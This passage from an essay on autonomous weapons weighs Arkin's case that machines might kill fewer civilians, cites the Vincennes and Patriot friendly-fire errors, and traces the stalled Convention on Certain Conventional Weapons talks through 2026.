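For weapons, this means nobody has to work out how a drone should weigh a child's life against a possible terrorist attack unless an army gives the drone that decision. I find this harder to apply to ships, which have to survive missiles that arrive in seconds, but the Phalanx defends them without any moral reasoning, as van Wynsberghe and Robbins would want.

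The strongest reply compares machines with actual soldiers. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), the roboticist Ronald Arkin argued that a robot can wait for certainty before firing because it doesn't need to protect itself, and that it feels no fear, anger or wish for revenge. He pointed to a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006, in which fewer than half of soldiers and marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect, and about one in ten reported having mistreated civilians. If a machine would kill fewer innocent people, those who refuse to use it have to explain why having a human make the decision is worth the additional deaths. Arkin does not claim that current machines are good enough, and he has supported a moratorium until they are.

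The mistakes people make in haste strengthen the case for autonomous weapons. On 3 July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had only a few minutes to decide while also fighting small boats. The ship's system correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but some of the crew reported that it was descending towards them, as an attacker would. A machine acting on its own data might not have made that mistake. But haste can also lead people to trust a machine that is wrong. In 2003 an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait misidentified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. Its crew had little time to check and fired, killing the two airmen.

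Finding out whether humans or machines make fewer errors requires trials, not opinion surveys. Both would face the same scenes, and someone would count the wrongful attacks and missed threats. Good results in one setting wouldn't carry over to every other. For example, residents of Zaporizhzhia now hang slanted plastic sheets over their gas tanks to confuse drones' cameras, according to 24ur. The sheets probably wouldn't fool a soldier for long.

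Evidence on perception can settle whether people oppose autonomous weapons, how firmly, and why. In a survey experiment with Americans, Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka found that attitudes depended heavily on whether people thought autonomous weapons made more mistakes than human-operated ones. They found only limited evidence that concern for dignity made people more likely to oppose the weapons. If this holds elsewhere, much of the opposition in polls would fade with demonstrably accurate machines, so campaigners could not cite all of it in support of a permanent ban. This would not weaken the dignity argument, which does not depend on how many people accept it.

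### Two more years in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one can block a proposal. Their 2021 review conference ended without a mandate to negotiate binding rules, after opposition from Russia, the United States and others, as Anews reported in *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots* (2021).

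The next review conference ended much the same way early on 21 November 2026, though with slightly more progress. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations on a set of rules. Instead, the members agreed to "elaborate" a possible agreement by 2028, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. A group of government experts will draft the text and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

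Larson reports that the ICRC wants to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects the operator cannot adequately predict and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. A ship's gun that shoots down missiles could remain legal under such a treaty. The drone in Zaporizhzhia would be a harder case. Its target was a tank, so the treaty would ban it only if its effects counted as unpredictable. Otherwise, its legality would depend on the treaty's restrictions and the existing rules that protect civilians.

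In October 2026, 163 states in a General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations on a treaty. Campaigners can cite the vote as a sign of the public conscience, and it is probably a better sign than a poll, since governments have lawyers and time to think. But Assembly votes don't bind the states building the weapons. Supporters of a ban could negotiate their own treaty outside the Convention, as campaigners and friendly governments did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Diplomats warned in 2021 that such a treaty would achieve little if the countries developing autonomous weapons stayed out.
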